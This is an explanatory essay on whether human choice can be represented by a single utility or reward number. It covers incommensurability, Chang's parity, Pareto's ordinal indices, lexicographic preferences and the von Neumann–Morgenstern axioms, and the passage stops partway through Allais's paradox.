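# Incommensurable values and scalar rewards: whether human choice can be reduced to a single number

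## What it would mean to reduce choice to one number

Economists, decision theorists and designers of learning machines usually describe what a chooser wants by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for options the chooser wants more. Economists call this number utility. Computer scientists who train machines by trial and error use a closely related number called reward. These numbers are useful because finding the best option then amounts to finding the largest number. Several philosophers object that sometimes neither of two options is better, yet they are not equally good. Two numbers cannot represent such a pair, because either one number is larger or they are equal.

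The legal philosopher Joseph Raz published the standard example in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives a version in which someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist, and would succeed in either. Neither career seems better, but it also seems wrong to call them equally good. Call the legal career L and the musical career M, and let L+ be the same legal career with slightly better pay, which makes it a little better than L. The best-known argument against reducing choice to one number depends on whether L+ is also better than M.

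### Numbers, rankings and units

A scalar is a single real number, such as the temperature of a room. A vector is a list of numbers, such as a career's salary, weekly hours and years of training.

A utility function is a rule that gives each option a scalar so that preferred options get higher numbers. For someone who prefers tea to coffee, a rule with $u(\text{tea}) = 2$ and $u(\text{coffee}) = 1$ will do. Stated exactly, $u$ represents a person's preferences when, for all options A and B,

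$$u(A) \ge u(B) \quad \text{if and only if the person weakly prefers A to B,}$$

where weakly preferring A to B means either preferring A or being indifferent between the two.

What we can infer from such numbers depends on the kind of scale. Ordinal numbers give only an order, like finishing positions in a race, which show who beat whom but not by how much. On an ordinal scale, the tea drinker's 2 and 1 could just as well be 1,000 and −7. On a cardinal scale, ratios of differences are also meaningful. For example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 20 to 25, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit, where the steps are 18 and 9 degrees.

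The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, divides cardinal scales into interval and ratio scales. A thermometer gives an interval scale, which has no meaningful zero, so 20°F is not twice as hot as 10°F. A yardstick gives a ratio scale, so a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick. If $u$ is ordinal, any order-preserving function of $u$ can replace it without loss. On an interval scale only $au + b$ can replace it, and on a ratio scale only $au$, with $a > 0$ in both cases.

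The phrase "one number" covers two claims. The weaker claim is that every option has a place in a single ranking, ties allowed. The stronger claim is that the ranking also has a unit of measurement. If goodness as a career had a unit, there would be a true answer to how many units better M is than L, or how many times as good. Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) offers a mock unit, the "flourishon", which nobody knows how to count.

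Even the modest claim needs two assumptions, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other (or, for preferences, weakly preferred to it). A diner with complete preferences over a menu can compare any two dishes and either rank them or call them tied. Transitivity means that when A is at least as good as B, it is also at least as good as any option C that B equals or beats. Real numbers ordered by size have both properties, so a relation that lacks either one cannot match the order of any set of numbers.

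"At least as good" means better or equally good. Completeness for value therefore means that, for any two options, the first is better, the second is better, or they are equally good. Chang calls this the Trichotomy Thesis, and in *Featured Philosopher* (2015) she traces its appeal to an analogy with physical quantities. One suitcase must be heavier than another, lighter, or the same weight. She thinks people assume, without noticing, that justice, beauty and kindness behave like weight. If neither L nor M is at least as good as the other, completeness fails for careers, and no utility function of either kind represents how good they are.

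### Values and the options that carry them

"Incommensurable" originally described lengths. The Pythagoreans discovered that no ratio of whole numbers gives the diagonal of a square whose side is 1. Chang points out that the example fails by modern standards, because 1 and √2 can both be placed among the real numbers. But even a mathematician who knew only whole numbers and their ratios could see that the diagonal was longer than the side, so two things can be comparable even if they lack a common measure.

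Values also differ from the things people choose. Liberty, equality, pleasure and fairness are abstract values. Careers, tax policies and holidays are options, which have values to a greater or lesser degree. (Philosophers often write "bearers of value", which also covers things nobody can choose, like a sunset.) Two values are incommensurable when no cardinal scale measures both. Chang distinguishes a weak thesis, that no single unit measures all values, from a strong one, that no single unit measures any two. Even the weak thesis, if true, rules out measuring every value in dollars.

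Neither thesis implies that the options cannot be compared. An outstanding instance of one value can be better than a trivial instance of another, even if the two values share no unit. Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays compares Mozart with "Talentlessi", an invented and very bad painter. Mozart is plainly the more creative, though music and painting share no unit of creativity. *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, a later handbook chapter by Chang, uses justice and mercy. There may be no unit for both, yet a state policy of proportional punishment does more for a government's legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a parking ticket. The same applies to Raz's careers. Even if artistic fulfilment and financial security have no common unit, a long and celebrated life as a clarinettist is better than a legal career that ends in disbarment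 after a month.

If two options cannot be compared at all, then no single unit can measure both, because we could compare them by their measurements in that unit.

The number of values does not settle whether options can be compared, either. Someone who holds that pleasure is the only value might still wonder how to rank a languid afternoon in the sun against the sharp pleasure of hearing good news. Chang credits John Stuart Mill with observing that a single value can have qualities as well as quantities, and differences in quality could in principle prevent a comparison.

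Any comparison must also be made in some respect. Chang points out that cheese tastes better than chalk, though the two are proverbially impossible to compare. Apples, likewise, are worse than oranges for preventing scurvy. Chang calls the respect the "covering consideration" because it must apply to both items. Tastiness can't be used to compare the number four with the colour blue, because neither can have a taste. She calls such cases "noncomparable" and argues that they never come up in real choices.

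In Raz's example, the covering consideration is goodness as a career for the person choosing. L may well be better than M with respect to financial security without being the better career. Similarly, better pay makes L+ better than L only because pay counts towards how good a career is. *Hard Choices* warns about versions of the example in which the improvement is an extra benefit, such as a dollar or a beach holiday, that has no bearing on the comparison.

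### The disputed words

Authors use the subject's terms in conflicting ways, so a reader can easily mistake a difference in wording for a disagreement. Chang counts six uses of "incommensurable" in ethics alone. Isaiah Berlin applied it to values that nobody can fully realise together. Raz applies it to options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his definition, in which two options are incommensurable if it is false that "either one is better than the other or they are of equal value", and he treats "incomparable" as a synonym. Chang uses "incommensurable" for the lack of a common unit and "incomparable" for the failure of comparison. In the topic summary on PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, "incommensurable", "incommensurate" and "incomparable" all mean the same. The philosopher John Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, prefers "incommensurate" for options,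 which usefully leaves "incommensurable" free for values.

From here on, the terms have the following meanings.

| Term | Applies to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | values | They have no common unit of measurement. |
| Incommensurate | options | Neither is better, and they are not equally good either, whatever the explanation. |
| Incomparable | options | No positive relation of value holds between them at all. |
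| On a par | options | They are comparable, yet neither better, worse nor equally good (Chang's proposal). |

A positive relation states how two things compare. "Better than" is a positive relation, but "not better than" only rules one out. "Incommensurate" is used here as a neutral term that leaves the explanation open. L and M might be incommensurate because they are incomparable, because they are on a par, or, as Broome holds, because "better" is a vague word like "bald" and neither definitely applies nor definitely fails to apply in such cases. If M is in fact the better career but the chooser cannot find this out, L and M only seem incommensurate.

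### Four questions

Whether choice reduces to one number is really four questions, and the evidence that bears on one of them may be worthless for another.

1. Does one number per option describe what people choose? Here the number summarises behaviour, and the evidence is a record of choices.
2. Does the brain compute such a number? This concerns mechanism. A formula can fit behaviour that some quite different process produces.
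3. Does value itself have that structure? This asks how L and M are related as careers, whatever anyone chooses and whatever goes on in anyone's head.
4. Can an engineer write a machine's goal as one number? This is a question about design, and about whether the written goal is the one the engineer had in mind.

People easily confuse the question about choices with the question about value, but the two can have different answers. Suppose the person in Raz's example cannot settle between law and music, so she tosses a coin and resolves to abide by the result for good. If the coin favours music, she will choose M over both L+ and L, and L+ over L. The numbers M = 3, L+ = 2 and L = 1 describe those choices perfectly. If the coin favours law, she will choose both L+ and L over M, and L+ over L, and the numbers L+ = 3, L = 2 and M = 1 will fit equally well. The careers are the same in both cases,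 and the toss determines whether M gets a higher number than L. A perfect fit therefore does not show whether M is better than L, worse, equally good or none of these.

Chang's *Introduction* describes a related case in which the judge of a piano competition must award first prize to either Anastice or Beatrice for musical talent. Suppose the two are incomparable in talent. The judge can still decide, for instance by asking instead whose phrasing was more delightful. Chang warns against inferring from the decision that the pianists were comparable in talent all along.

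A programmer can give a chess program 1 for a win, a half for a draw and 0 for a loss without taking a view on careers in law and music.

### Who defends the reduction and who denies it

The ambitious claim about value comes from classical utilitarianism. Jeremy Bentham proposed to measure everything of value in units of pleasure, and on the traditional reading Mill did the same with happiness. Mark Reiff reports in *Incommensurability and moral value* that some theorists still hold that all values reduce to "a single super-value". Donald Regan defends complete comparability, which requires a ranking but no unit, and Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl have more recently argued for it from the way comparative words work. Broome thinks it can be indeterminate whether an option like L is better than, worse than or exactly as good as one like M, but he does not think any fourth relation holds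 between them.

Raz, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Chang all deny that one of the three relations must always hold, but Chang disagrees with Raz about what follows. In 1997 she wrote that she thought no options were incomparable, and she has since argued that cases like Raz's involve a fourth relation, parity.

The single number also has defenders in the dispute about machines. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critical survey, reports that the dominant approach to fitting AI systems to human values, in both theory and practice, defines those values as preferences, often called utility or reward. Chang has applied her objection to AI. Michael Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* records a February 2025 talk in which she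 described two "fundamental mistakes about human values embedded in AI design". In an interview a year later, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she named the assumption that one of two values must be better than, worse than or equal to the other, and said that ethics, law and economics all rest on it.

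## Ordinal utility: how Pareto and his successors gave many goods one index

Like Bentham, most nineteenth-century economists took utility to be an amount of pleasure. William Stanley Jevons wrote his *Theory of Political Economy* (1871) as a calculus of pleasure and pain, and Francis Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), proposed the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice as the unit of measurement. On this view, amounts of pleasure exist before choices and explain them. The pleasure someone gets from a loaf of bread and from a bottle of wine could be measured in the same unit, and she would buy whatever gave her the largest total.

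Over the following decades, economists found that they could still represent utility with a single number without treating it as a measure of pleasure. A person must be able to rank the options, but the number doesn't need a unit.

### Pareto starts from the curves

The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto did most to bring this about, mainly in his textbook *Manuale di economia politica* (1919), first published in 1906. Pareto complains there that economists had treated usefulness as a property of water itself, when the usefulness of a litre depends on who gets it and whether that person is dying of thirst or has already drunk enough. Jevons and others had fixed this by asking how useful one more litre would be to someone who already had a known quantity.

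A deeper fault was that everyone, Pareto included, had assumed that pleasure was a quantity without proving it or explaining how to measure it. Pareto credits the American economist Irving Fisher with exposing this weakness. According to Cirillo's *Pareto's Contribution to Utility Theory*, Pareto also admitted that the second part of Fisher's 1892 book on value and prices had anticipated his own solution.

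That solution reversed Edgeworth's order of explanation. Edgeworth had assumed that utility exists and deduced from it which combinations of goods a person finds equally attractive. Pareto took those combinations as his starting facts. Mornati's biography *Vilfredo Pareto* (2020) traces the idea to a talk that Pareto prepared for a student society in Lausanne in December 1898. Pareto thought one could collect these facts just by having a person state which combinations are "exactly the same" to him, without asking why.

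The *Manuale* gives the example of a man with 1 kg of bread and 1 kg of wine. He would accept a little less bread in return for enough extra wine, and he is indifferent among the following combinations.

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread (kg) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Wine (kg) | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

On a graph with bread on one axis and wine on the other, a line through these points is an indifference curve. The table also shows the rate at which the man will exchange one good for the other. When he has plenty of bread, 0.1 kg of wine is enough to make up for losing 0.2 kg of bread. Once he is down to 1 kg of bread, he wants 0.4 kg of wine for the same loss.

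Every other combination lies on exactly one indifference curve. Pareto gives each curve an ordinal number, which he calls an index. The curve above gets the index 1, and the curve through 1.1 kg of bread and 1.1 kg of wine, which the man prefers, gets 1.1. In 1900, as Mornati recounts, Pareto pictured this as a book. Combinations the man likes equally share a page, and the pages run in order of preference, so the page number serves as the index. Once the economist has the book, Pareto writes, "the individual may even disappear, provided he leaves us this photo of his tastes" (Cirillo's translation).

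Pareto's notion of indifference assumes, without argument, that preferences are complete. He describes the man as preferring neither combination and not knowing which to choose. The same is true of the person choosing a career in Raz's example, so by Pareto's test she is indifferent and the two careers get the same index, even if they are not equally good. Elsewhere Pareto asks whether the reader would rather have a barrel of wine or a watch, and remarks that the answer comes quickly, which is reasonable to assume for everyday goods.

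### An index for loaves and bottles

Suppose someone's ranking of bundles of bread and wine fits the formula

$$u(x, y) = xy,$$

where $x$ is the number of loaves and $y$ the number of bottles. Two loaves and six bottles score 12, and so do three loaves and four bottles, so she is indifferent between them. Four loaves and four bottles score 16, so she prefers that bundle to both. The logarithm of $xy$ is an equally good index, because taking logarithms never changes which of two positive numbers is larger.

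| Bundle (loaves, bottles) | $xy$ | $\ln(xy)$ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 6) | 12 | 2.485 |
| (3, 4) | 12 | 2.485 |
| (4, 4) | 16 | 2.773 |
| (4, 5) | 20 | 2.996 |

Both columns give the same order but different distances. In the first column, the steps from (3, 4) to (4, 4) and from (4, 4) to (4, 5) are equal. In the second, they are 0.288 and 0.223. Her ranking fits both columns equally well, so the question of which step does more for her has no answer.

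The rate of exchange does survive the change of numbers. Along the curve where $xy = 12$, the number of bottles is $12/x$, and the slope of that curve is $-12/x^2$, which equals $-y/x$. At (2, 6) she would therefore give up bottles for a little more bread at a rate of three bottles per loaf. At (3, 4) she would give up only one and a third. In general the rate is the ratio of what a little more of each good adds to the index:

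$$\frac{\partial u / \partial x}{\partial u / \partial y} = \frac{y}{x}.$$

Replacing $u$ with an increasing function $f(u)$ multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction by $f'(u)$, which cancels. Economists call this ratio the marginal rate of substitution. John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen rebuilt the theory of demand on it in 1934, so they no longer had to mention amounts of utility.

The rate is enough to predict purchases. If a loaf costs 3 francs, a bottle costs 1 franc, and she has 12 francs to spend, she can afford (1, 9), (2, 6) or (3, 3), among other bundles. These score 9, 12 and 9, and (2, 6) is the best she can do. At that point her own rate of exchange, three bottles per loaf, equals the shop's. Pareto pictured the indifference curves as contour lines on a hill. Her budget sets a path across the hill, and she stops at the highest point on the path, where it just touches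 a contour. Infinitely many hills of differing steepness share the same contour map, and she stops at the same place on all of them.

Pareto himself did not entirely abandon the older view. Cirillo reports that Joseph Schumpeter and Hicks noticed this, and cites as an example Pareto's use of Edgeworth's definition of complementary goods. By that definition, bread and wine are complements if having more wine increases the utility an extra loaf adds, and rivals if it decreases it. Suppose someone has $x$ loaves of bread and $y$ bottles of wine. With the index $xy$, an extra loaf adds $y$, so the goods are complements. With $\ln x + \ln y$, an extra loaf adds the same amount however much wine there is, so they are neither. With $-1/(xy)$, they are rivals. All three indices rank the bundles in the same order and so describe the same tastes, so the classification must depend on the choice of index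 rather than on the goods themselves.

Pareto identified one case in which the index is less arbitrary. If each good contributes an amount that depends only on its own quantity, and the index is the sum of these contributions, then only its zero and unit remain to be chosen. In the example, the index must be $a(\ln x + \ln y) + b$ with $a > 0$. But $xy$ ranks the bundles in the same order, so the ranking of bundles alone gives no reason to require a sum. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later found such a reason in how people rank gambles.

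### Which rankings have an index

Pareto drew his curves for two goods. The mathematician Vito Volterra, who reviewed the *Manuale* in 1906, pointed out a difficulty with three or more. Suppose we know only the rates at which a person would make small exchanges, whatever goods she holds. With three goods, those rates may allow her to make a series of tiny swaps, each of which leaves her indifferent, and end up with more of everything than she started with. No index can represent such rates, and Pareto accepted the point.

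The remedy is to start from a ranking of whole bundles and ask what conditions it must meet for a utility function to represent it. Debreu (1954), in *Representation of a preference ordering by a numerical function*, gave the standard answer. If the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, then a continuous utility function represents it. Continuity means that when someone strictly prefers A to B, she also prefers every bundle close enough to A to every bundle close enough to B.

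The proof is short if we assume that more of either good is always better, which Debreu's theorem does not require. The bundle (2, 6) is then better than (2, 2) and worse than (6, 6). So as $t$ increases from 2 to 6, the bundle $(t, t)$, which has equal amounts of bread and wine, goes from worse than (2, 6) to better. Completeness means that every $(t, t)$ can be compared with (2, 6), and continuity means that $(t, t)$ must be exactly as good as (2, 6) at some point along the way. The value of $t$ at that point is the index of (2, 6). For the person whose ranking fits $xy$, it is $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.46, while the index of (4, 4) is 4. Transitivity guarantees that the indices put all bundles in the right order.

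The same procedure works for any number of goods, as long as the comparison bundle contains equal amounts of each.

The procedure depends on completeness. Suppose that the person finds (2, 6) better than (3.2, 3.2) and worse than (3.8, 3.8), but that for every $t$ between 3.2 and 3.8 she can neither rank (2, 6) against $(t, t)$ nor call them equally good. Then no bundle of equal amounts is indifferent to (2, 6), and the procedure can't assign (2, 6) a number. Choosing 3.5 for convenience would wrongly imply that she is indifferent between (2, 6) and (3.5, 3.5).

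### A complete ranking with no utility function

Completeness and transitivity do not guarantee that a utility function exists. The usual counterexample is the lexicographic ranking, which orders bundles as a dictionary orders words. The bundle with more of the first good ranks higher, however small the difference, and the second good matters only when the amounts of the first are equal. John Rawls gave basic liberties this sort of priority over economic gains in his theory of justice. A lexicographic ranking is complete and transitive, but no utility function represents it if the amounts of the goods can be any non-negative real numbers.

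To see why, suppose that some function $u$ did. For each amount $x$ of the first good, she prefers $(x, 1)$ to $(x, 0)$, so $u(x, 1)$ is larger than $u(x, 0)$. Between any two different real numbers there is a rational number, that is, a ratio of whole numbers. Pick one between $u(x, 0)$ and $u(x, 1)$ and call it $r(x)$. Now take a larger amount $x'$. She prefers $(x', 0)$ to $(x, 1)$, because the first good always takes priority, and therefore

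$$u(x, 0) < r(x) < u(x, 1) < u(x', 0) < r(x') < u(x', 1).$$

So $r(x)$ and $r(x')$ are different, and every amount of the first good has its own rational number. But Georg Cantor proved that the rational numbers can be put in a list, first, second, third and so on, while no such list includes every real number between 0 and 1. There are therefore too few rational numbers for each amount to have its own, so $u$ cannot exist.

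Debreu's theorem does not apply here because the ranking is not continuous. She prefers each of $(1.1, 0)$, $(1.01, 0)$, $(1.001, 0)$ and so on to $(1, 5)$, but she prefers $(1, 5)$ to their limit, $(1, 0)$. She also has no marginal rate of substitution, because no amount of the second good makes up for the slightest loss of the first. Each of her indifference curves is a single point.

Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, complains that finance textbooks wrongly treat comparability and transitivity as enough to guarantee a utility function, and cites one by Eugene Fama and Merton Miller. Varma adds that the claim fails even for amounts of a single good.

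The proof that no single index can represent a lexicographic ranking may matter less outside mathematics, because it needs a continuum of amounts. Pareto had already conceded that real quantities move in jumps, as when a man goes from ten handkerchiefs to eleven. If the first good comes only in whole units, $u(x, y) = x + y/(1+y)$ represents the lexicographic ranking, because the second term never reaches 1. For a finite menu, we can represent any complete and transitive ranking by letting each option's utility be the number of options on the menu that it is at least as good as. Someone who always puts liberty before wealth is therefore a poor example of a person whose values can't be reduced to a single number. On a continuum she needs two numbers, compared in order, but she always knows which option she prefers.

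### From one person's wants to the state of a society

Pareto reserved the word "utility" for what benefits a person's health or development, and coined "ophelimity" for a thing's capacity to satisfy a desire, healthy or not. Morphine has ophelimity for an addict, who wants it and will pay for it, even though it is harmful. Pareto's indices measure ophelimity. Later economists returned to the word "utility" but usually meant ophelimity, which helps explain why people so easily mistake a number that summarises choices for a measure of what is good.

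Adding up the ordinal indices of a society's members does not give a reliable index for the whole society, because the ranking of the totals can depend on which numbers we use to represent the same preferences. Suppose that in state S Ann's bundle scores 12 and Bob's 16, while in state T Ann's scores 20 and Bob's 9. The totals are 28 for S and 29 for T, so T appears better. If we replace all four scores with their natural logarithms, which leaves each person's preferences unchanged, the totals are 5.26 for S and 5.19 for T, so S appears better.

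Mornati (2013) recounts in *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto* that, in an 1894 article, Pareto expressed each person's ophelimity as a quantity of one chosen good and summed the quantities across society. His friend Maffeo Pantaleoni and the economist Enrico Barone objected that different people's ophelimities are not the same kind of thing and cannot be added. Pareto then revised the argument to rely only on whether each person gains or loses. A change that benefits everyone increases ophelimity for the society, and one that harms everyone reduces it. If some people gain and others lose, there is no common unit for comparing the gains with the losses.

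The modern Pareto criterion follows from this, and it ranks one state of society above another if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other. In the *Manuale*, a society has reached its maximum of ophelimity when every small move away from its position would help some members and hurt others. Many very different positions meet this condition, including some in which one person has nearly everything. Engineers have since borrowed the idea for machines with several objectives.

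Neither S nor T is better by this criterion, since Ann prefers T and Bob prefers S. Nor are they equally good, because nobody is indifferent. This holds even if Ann would gain a house and Bob would lose a loaf. The criterion ranks states transitively but leaves many pairs unranked, so no utility function can represent the ranking. These gaps arise because the criterion doesn't compare Ann's gain with Bob's loss. Someone willing to compare them might easily rank S and T. Pareto held that pure economics could not make this comparison, and Mornati notes that Pareto left it to the government in his sociology.

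### Neurath, Mises and the planner's unit

A socialist government that ran the whole economy would constantly have to make such comparisons, and after the First World War economists argued over whether it would need a single unit to make them. The Austrian philosopher and economist Otto Neurath thought it would not. In essays such as "Economic Plan and Calculation in Kind", he proposed that planners calculate in physical quantities and living conditions instead of money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Otto Neurath*, he rejected any universal unit of calculation and held that social welfare has many factors that do not reduce to one.

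Suppose that planners who need electricity can either burn coal, which uses up a resource and harms the miners' lungs, or dam a river, which takes more labour now and floods a valley. Neurath's planners would list the tonnes of coal, hours of work, cases of illness and hectares under water for each plan, then judge the plans as wholes.

His Viennese opponent Ludwig von Mises thought this hopeless. He wrote in *Human Action* (1949) that calculation in kind is worthless because "one cannot add or subtract numbers of different kinds". He was right about the arithmetic, but this doesn't rule out ranking the plans, since a ranking does not require addition. The shopper with two loaves and six bottles has an index for every bundle without ever adding loaves to bottles.

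Mises had a better argument, about complexity. Greenwood (2006), in *Commensurability and beyond*, reads him as accepting that people have values with no price, but holding that producers need money prices to evaluate the factors of production. A planner who must choose among thousands of ways of making thousands of intermediate goods cannot draw up and judge a list for each. Prices make the task manageable because they summarise rates of exchange. When a loaf of bread costs three times as much as a bottle of wine, everyone who buys both adjusts her purchases until one more loaf is worth about three more bottles to her. Pareto had anticipated part of this in the *Manuale*. He thought a socialist state might abolish prices as sums that people pay, but would have to keep them in its accounts, or its ministry of production would grope about like a blind man. He did not think this refuted socialism,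 and concluded that pure economics could not decide between the two systems.

Greenwood faults Neurath for refusing to look for non-market ways to make things commensurable to some degree. Suzuki (2006) defends Neurath in *Reconsidering 'the Socialist Calculation Debate' in Respect of 'Incommensurability'* and observes that the debate involved different kinds of incommensurability. The lack of a common unit for coal and lungs is one kind, and it is compatible with a single index. If the planners can rank every plan against every other, ties included, and their ranking is transitive, they can number the plans from worst to best however many columns the lists have. They cannot do this if they find that neither the dam nor the coal mine is the better plan and that the two are not equally good either, even if each list has only one column.

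## Von Neumann and Morgenstern: measuring utility with gambles

Pareto's index shows which bundles a person prefers but not by how much. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. We can't tell from her ranking alone whether the step from milk to coffee is larger than the step from coffee to tea. Suppose we then offer her a choice between coffee and a coin toss that gives her either tea or milk. If she takes the coffee, we have some reason to place it more than halfway from milk to tea in utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), used this example to show how a ranking of gambles could give utility a unit.

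Pareto had already noticed that utility would have a unit if people could judge which of two improvements was larger. Von Neumann and Morgenstern objected that nobody could observe such judgements reproducibly. With gambles, a person only has to say which of two options she prefers, as she does when ranking drinks. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey had the same idea in 1926 and von Neumann rediscovered it. Von Neumann used it in game theory, where players who choose their moves at random have to compare gambles.

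### The four axioms

A gamble is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure outcome is a gamble with probability 1. The expression $pA + (1-p)C$ means the gamble that gives A with probability $p$ and C otherwise. The theorem assumes four things about a person's preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) states them in modern form.

1. Completeness: of any two gambles, she weakly prefers at least one to the other.
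2. Transitivity: if she weakly prefers A to B and B to C, she weakly prefers A to C.
3. Independence: for any C and any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, she weakly prefers A to B if and only if she weakly prefers $pA + (1-p)C$ to $pB + (1-p)C$.
4. Continuity: if she weakly prefers A to B and B to C, there is some $p$ at which she is indifferent between B and $pA + (1-p)C$.

Completeness is now a stronger assumption than it was for Pareto, because someone choosing among three careers must also be able to compare every gamble over them. The usual defence of transitivity is that a person with cyclical preferences might pay for a series of trades that brings her back to where she started.

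Independence means that if she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate. The chance of chocolate is the same either way, so it shouldn't affect her choice. Continuity rules out absolute priorities of the kind in a lexicographic ranking. Someone who would refuse any risk of death, however small, in return for a dollar violates it. (Most people who think they feel this way will still cross a road to save a dollar.)

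Von Neumann and Morgenstern didn't list independence among their axioms. Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, notes that it became prominent only in later versions. They did assume that a two-stage gamble is equivalent to a one-stage gamble with the same overall probabilities, so a 50% chance of a 50% chance of a job is equivalent to a 25% chance of the job.

The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that she weakly prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The expected utility of a gamble that gives outcome $x_1$ with probability $p_1$, $x_2$ with probability $p_2$ and so on is

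$$p_1u(x_1) + p_2u(x_2) + \dots + p_nu(x_n).$$

Only $au + b$, with $a > 0$, can replace $u$ in this formula. Utility is therefore on an interval scale, like temperature on an ordinary thermometer, a comparison von Neumann and Morgenstern made themselves. When people could only tell that one body was warmer than another, they could use any numbers in the right order for temperature. Once they had thermometers, they could choose only the zero and the unit. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, about time, because the four axioms are not quite enough for a machine that collects a reward at every step.

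### Finding the number for a career

Suppose a person thinks astronomer is the best career open to her and debt collector the worst. We can assign these careers utilities of 1 and 0. These numbers are arbitrary, like 0 and 100 degrees for the freezing and boiling points of water.

We can find the utility of the musical career M by asking whether she would rather have M for certain or a gamble that makes her an astronomer with probability $p$ and a debt collector otherwise. At $p = 0.9$ she takes the gamble, and at $p = 0.3$ she takes M. We adjust $p$ until she is indifferent, which happens at $p = 0.6$. The expected utility of that gamble is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6$, so the utility of M is 0.6. Suppose the same method gives the legal career L a utility of 0.5.

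We can now predict choices she has not yet made. For example, suppose she can have either M or a coin toss between astronomer and L. The toss has an expected utility of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, so she should prefer it to M.

The axioms explain why. She is indifferent between L and an even chance of astronomer or debt collector, so independence lets us replace L with that gamble. The toss then makes her an astronomer with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ and a debt collector otherwise. M is only as attractive to her as a 60% chance of becoming an astronomer. By the same method, we can turn any gamble over careers into a gamble between the best and the worst. Its expected utility is then the probability of getting the best career, which is the main idea of the proof.

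Because this is an interval scale, we can say that the step from L to the musical career, M, is a quarter of the step from M to astronomer, but we can't say how many times as good M is as L.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities to be long-run frequencies, which fits repeatable events such as dice rolls better than the choice of a career. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to prospects without stated probabilities. But the person's answers can still only be about imaginary gambles, because no real lottery offers a career in astronomy as a prize.

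### What the number means

A utility of 0.6 doesn't show that M would bring 60% of the pleasure of being an astronomer. Suppose someone is indifferent between \$400,000 for certain and an even chance of \$1 million or nothing. This method places the utility of \$400,000 halfway between the utilities of nothing and \$1 million. She might be indifferent because she would enjoy the first \$400,000 as much as the next \$600,000, or because she would enjoy every dollar equally but dislikes taking risks. The utility is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which explanation is right.

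Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered whether people might like or dislike gambling for its own sake. They conceded that they had practically defined utility as the quantity whose expected value guides choice, and that their theory could not consistently include a separate "utility of gambling". Some of their followers nevertheless took the utility scale to measure how strongly people prefer one thing to another, while others denied this. Mongin recounts that the French economist Maurice Allais disagreed with both groups, holding that strength of preference was real but had to be measured without gambles. In a 1952 questionnaire, Allais asked people whether their preference for inheriting 10 million francs over nothing was stronger than their preference for 150 million over 10 million.

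The method also doesn't compare one person's utility with another's, as von Neumann and Morgenstern said more than once. Each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so if we add Ann's and Bob's utilities for each of two options, which total is larger can still depend on the scales we choose. Making everyone's scale run from 0 to 1 would be a moral decision to count each person's best and worst outcomes equally, and no answers about gambles could justify it. Pareto's problem of how to add up different people's satisfactions therefore remains, even though each person's utility now has a unit.

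### Their doubt about completeness

The measurement requires a point at which the person is exactly indifferent between M and the gamble. Suppose someone else takes M when the chance of becoming an astronomer is below 50% and the gamble when it is above 70%. Between those figures, she neither prefers one to the other nor finds them equally good, so the method can't assign a number to M.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern granted that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither say which of two alternatives they prefer nor call them equally desirable. They thought how often this happens was a factual question that deserved study.

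Von Neumann and Morgenstern defended completeness by arguing that indifference curves need it too. A person who can't compare all the options has no complete set of indifference curves. If she can compare them, they said, asking her about gambles yields a numerical utility with very little extra assumed, and the curves become unnecessary. This argument works well against Pareto's followers, who had already accepted completeness, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept it. It also understates how much more is being assumed, because completeness now has to hold for gambles as well as for bundles of goods.

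They added that a mathematical theory without completeness was possible and would lead to "what may be described as a many-dimensional vector concept of utility". They considered it more complicated and less satisfactory, and did not develop it. Aumann later worked out such a theory in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962).

One of their footnotes describes a method that can hide this problem. To compare the utility of one unit of a good with that of two, the interviewer offers a choice between one unit for certain and some chance of getting two. If the person "cannot state a preference either way", that chance is the ratio of the two utilities. This works if preferences are complete. But for the person who is undecided at every chance from 50% to 70%, it would give M a utility of 0.55 if the interviewer happened to ask about 55% and 0.65 if he asked about 65%.

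### Allais's gambles

In 1952 Allais devised two choices that challenged the independence axiom, which he published in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque* (1953). The prizes were very large, since 100 million francs was then worth about \$285,000. The first choice is between A and B.

- A: 100 million francs for certain.
- B: a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

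The second is between C and D.

- C: an 11% chance of 100 million, otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of 500 million, otherwise nothing.

Allais claimed that very prudent people would choose A over B, to be sure of a fortune, but D over C, because 10% is hardly worse than 11% and the prize is five times as large. No utilities fit both choices. If A is better than B, then

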